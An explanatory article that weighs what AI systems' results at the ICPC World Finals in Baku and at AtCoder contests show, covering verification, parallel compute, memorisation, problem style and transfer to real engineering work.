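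Sharing one computer constrained the student teams. Arizona State University says that with less than two minutes left in Baku, one of its students was still typing while his two teammates checked his work over his shoulder.

### What ICPC checked

ICPC confirmed that Gemini's submitted solutions were complete and accepted. Lin and Cheng add that this review did not cover Google's system, its processes or the underlying model. The only account of how Gemini produced the solutions comes from Google.

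The announcement about OpenAI's entry referred to "ICPC oversight", and one Codeforces user asked what that involved. VentureBeat also says the organisers supervised both entries, but not what they checked. The companies' wording was ambiguous enough that one user concluded Google DeepMind's staff had used Gemini as a tool while OpenAI's system was fully automatic, and another concluded the opposite. A third doubted that OpenAI's experimental model existed.

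Both companies released their programs, so anyone can read and test them, but a correct program does not show who wrote it. ICPC monitors its student teams much more closely than the AI entries. For the next final, it plans to put a webcam on every workstation to record images and audio of the team throughout the contest.

The scores can be explained without secret human help, although such help was possible because both companies could call on very strong competitive programmers. Other models have since reached similar levels in runs with published methods. These include the open-weight model that solved ten of the same 12 problems, although those problems were public by then.

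### How the organisers and companies read the results

Bill Poucher, ICPC's executive director, congratulated Google DeepMind and called Gemini's result "a key moment in defining the AI tools and academic standards" that the next generation will need. His statement is mainly about education and does not say that the contest was a fair match between Gemini and the students. NWERC's *Northwestern Europe Regional Contest 2026* lists Google Cloud and Google DeepMind among ICPC's global sponsors. The sponsorship is a reason to give his praise less weight, but it does not affect whether the programs were correct.

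Lin and Cheng make a much larger claim for Google DeepMind's result, calling it a significant step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people across most intellectual work. They argue that contestants must understand a complex problem, plan a solution in several steps and carry it out without mistakes, and that designing a drug or a microchip takes the same skills.

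Google DeepMind also presents Gemini as a partner for human programmers. St. Petersburg State University solved every problem except C, and Gemini solved C, so together they solved the full set. OpenAI's system solved every problem on its own, which makes the contest a weak example of people and AI needing each other.

In his interview with The Neuron, summarised by Crouse, El-Kishky said that competitions are "not really an end goal in themselves" but a way to measure progress. By that measure, progress had been fast. He recalled that GPT-4's attempts at such problems were so poor that they would crash the sandbox. He said OpenAI sees increasing human knowledge as the real purpose of AI models, and wants agents that can work independently for days, weeks or months.

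### Computing power and parallel copies

Much of the online argument about the results concerned computing power. Critics said that using the companies' resources was like giving a student team a week instead of five hours. Others replied that the contest limits elapsed time, and the AI systems had kept to that limit.

ICPC limits each team to three people and one computer, as well as to five hours. An AI system can get around the limits on people and computers by running copies in parallel. Suppose that a contestant and an AI system each need 30 minutes per problem, for ten problems. The contestant solves them one at a time, finishing at minutes 30, 60, 90 and so on up to 300. These times add up to a penalty time of 1,650 minutes. The AI system runs ten copies that all finish at minute 30, so its penalty time is 300 minutes. If each problem took an hour instead, the contestant would solve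 only five before time ran out, while the AI system would still solve all ten.

Gemini's penalty time of 677 minutes, against 1,116 for the University of Tokyo, is poor evidence that it solved individual problems faster. Both penalty time and the number of problems solved depend partly on how many copies of its model a company can run.

Parallel copies also allow many attempts at the same problem. If a model writes a correct program with probability p, and its n attempts are independent, then:

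probability of at least one correct program = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has about a 10% chance of producing at least one correct program in ten attempts and a 99% chance in 500. An outsider who doesn't know the number of attempts can't tell a model that nearly always solves the problem from one that rarely does.

More attempts do not help a model that has no chance of finding the method, and the system still has to recognise the correct program. In the example with 500 attempts, a program picked at random would be wrong 99% of the time. OpenAI's system solved 11 problems on its first submission for each, so either most of its programs were correct or it was very good at choosing among them. It also made too few submissions to work out the hidden tests from them, a possibility a Codeforces user had raised.

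The companies could use their computing power to search for a fast program, but extra hardware could not make a slow one pass. ICPC runs submitted programs on judging machines that are as similar as possible to the teams' workstations, with fixed limits on time and memory. OpenAI said the Local Judge treated its programs the same way as the teams' programs.

Many commentators mainly cared whether a machine could solve such problems at all. The undisclosed compute matters little to that question, because a few years earlier few people would have expected any amount of compute to be enough. It matters much more to what the result meant for ordinary users. One Codeforces user asked whether the public version of GPT-5 could solve Problem C. Another replied that the expensive Pro version had spent more than 40 minutes on the opening problem of a recent top-division contest without solving it.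 This is a single anecdote, but it is consistent with a large performance gap between a product and the same model with more attempts and a second model to choose among them.

### Memory of past problems

A language model learns from far more text than any student could read, including old contest problems and their solutions. The students' printed notes are tiny by comparison. The ICPC European Championship, whose rules on notes resemble those of the World Finals, limits them to 25 pages and requires the text to be readable from half a metre away, so teams can't use tiny print to fit more in.

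Students also prepare by solving past problems, and the best know the standard algorithms by heart. Neither the students nor the AI systems had seen the Baku problems before the contest, so they could not have memorised the answers. Critics pointed out that a new contest problem is usually a new combination of familiar ideas, which favours whoever remembers the most.

Problem C is a useful test of this objection. Gemini's solution combined dynamic programming, the minimax theorem and ternary search, all textbook tools that a team could have described on a page or two of its notes. Solvers had to see that assigning priorities to the reservoirs would turn the problem into one these tools could solve, and no student team managed this. A larger memory may have helped Gemini notice the connection, perhaps because it had seen similar uses of the theorem, but looking up a stored answer can't account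 for the solution.

Memory makes it hard to infer an AI system's general ability from its score. A student who wins at ICPC after a few years of practice has shown that they can learn quickly from limited experience. The AI systems trained on vastly more material, so the same score is weaker evidence that they would learn an unfamiliar subject as fast.

### Do ICPC problems suit AI?

One Codeforces user attributed OpenAI's win to the "AI-friendly" style of ICPC problems. The company's other results in 2025 were consistent with this. Its system finished behind five students at the IOI, and another OpenAI model came second at the heuristics finals of AtCoder, a Japanese organiser of programming contests. In a heuristics contest, programs compete to find the best answer they can to a problem too hard to solve exactly. OpenAI's model ran for ten hours without human help and led early on, but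 a programmer known as Psyho overtook it.

AtCoder's World Tour Finals in July 2026 were a harder test, because they bring together the world's best competitive programmers, not only students. OpenAI sponsored that year's event, and its system competed against the Algorithm Division finalists in an exhibition match. Anyone who beat the system and finished first would win 600,000 yen. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300.

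According to Psyho, AtCoder's on-site algorithm problems require a lot of thought but relatively little code. Problems D and E were unusually hard even by that standard. After two hours, OpenAI's system had made several failed attempts at both, and no human had solved more than one problem. The system solved D after about three hours and E later. No human solved C or E.

Borys Minaiev, who was on ITMO's perfect-scoring ICPC team in 2015 and now works at OpenAI, said during the livestream that problems D and E were significantly harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen. In tests on earlier contests, the system had usually solved everything in under an hour. It consisted of a model comparable to GPT-5.6 and a small harness for using more test-time compute, and it had no internet access.

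The result shows that AI's success in programming contests no longer depends on ICPC's style of problem. IOI 2026, where the system built by Ficek and colleagues outscored every student, shows the same. Neither result shows that the 2025 systems would have done as well on other problems. Minaiev said that OpenAI could not have solved most of the AtCoder set six months earlier, so ICPC's problems may well have suited the systems that entered in Baku.

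As of early December 2026, Baku is the only World Finals at which OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's results can be compared with those of students working on the same day. Another World Finals would allow a more direct comparison, but ICPC has not held one since. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC* gave the dates of the next final as 15 to 20 November 2026, but ICPC now lists it for 4 to 9 April 2027.

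### What contest skill shows about other work

Google DeepMind's argument about drugs and microchips depends on contest skills carrying over to other work. In a contest, the organisers state exactly what the program must do, contestants know that a solution exists within the time limit, and the judge can check an answer quickly. An engineer or scientist, however, often has to decide what the problem is, with no guarantee that it has a solution.

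Heuristics contests are somewhat closer to engineering work, because there is no perfect answer and contestants can keep trying to improve their programs. In this respect, OpenAI's second place at the 2025 AtCoder heuristics finals is better evidence about engineering ability than its perfect ICPC score. But the organisers still chose the task and the scoring method, so the model didn't have to decide what was worth building.

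Neither company's result in Baku tested whether a model could keep a project on course for months with little feedback. An ICPC final lasts five hours, and the judge reports every failed submission. The agents that El-Kishky described in his interview would work for days, weeks or months. In drug design, a researcher may learn only after months of laboratory work that an early assumption was wrong.
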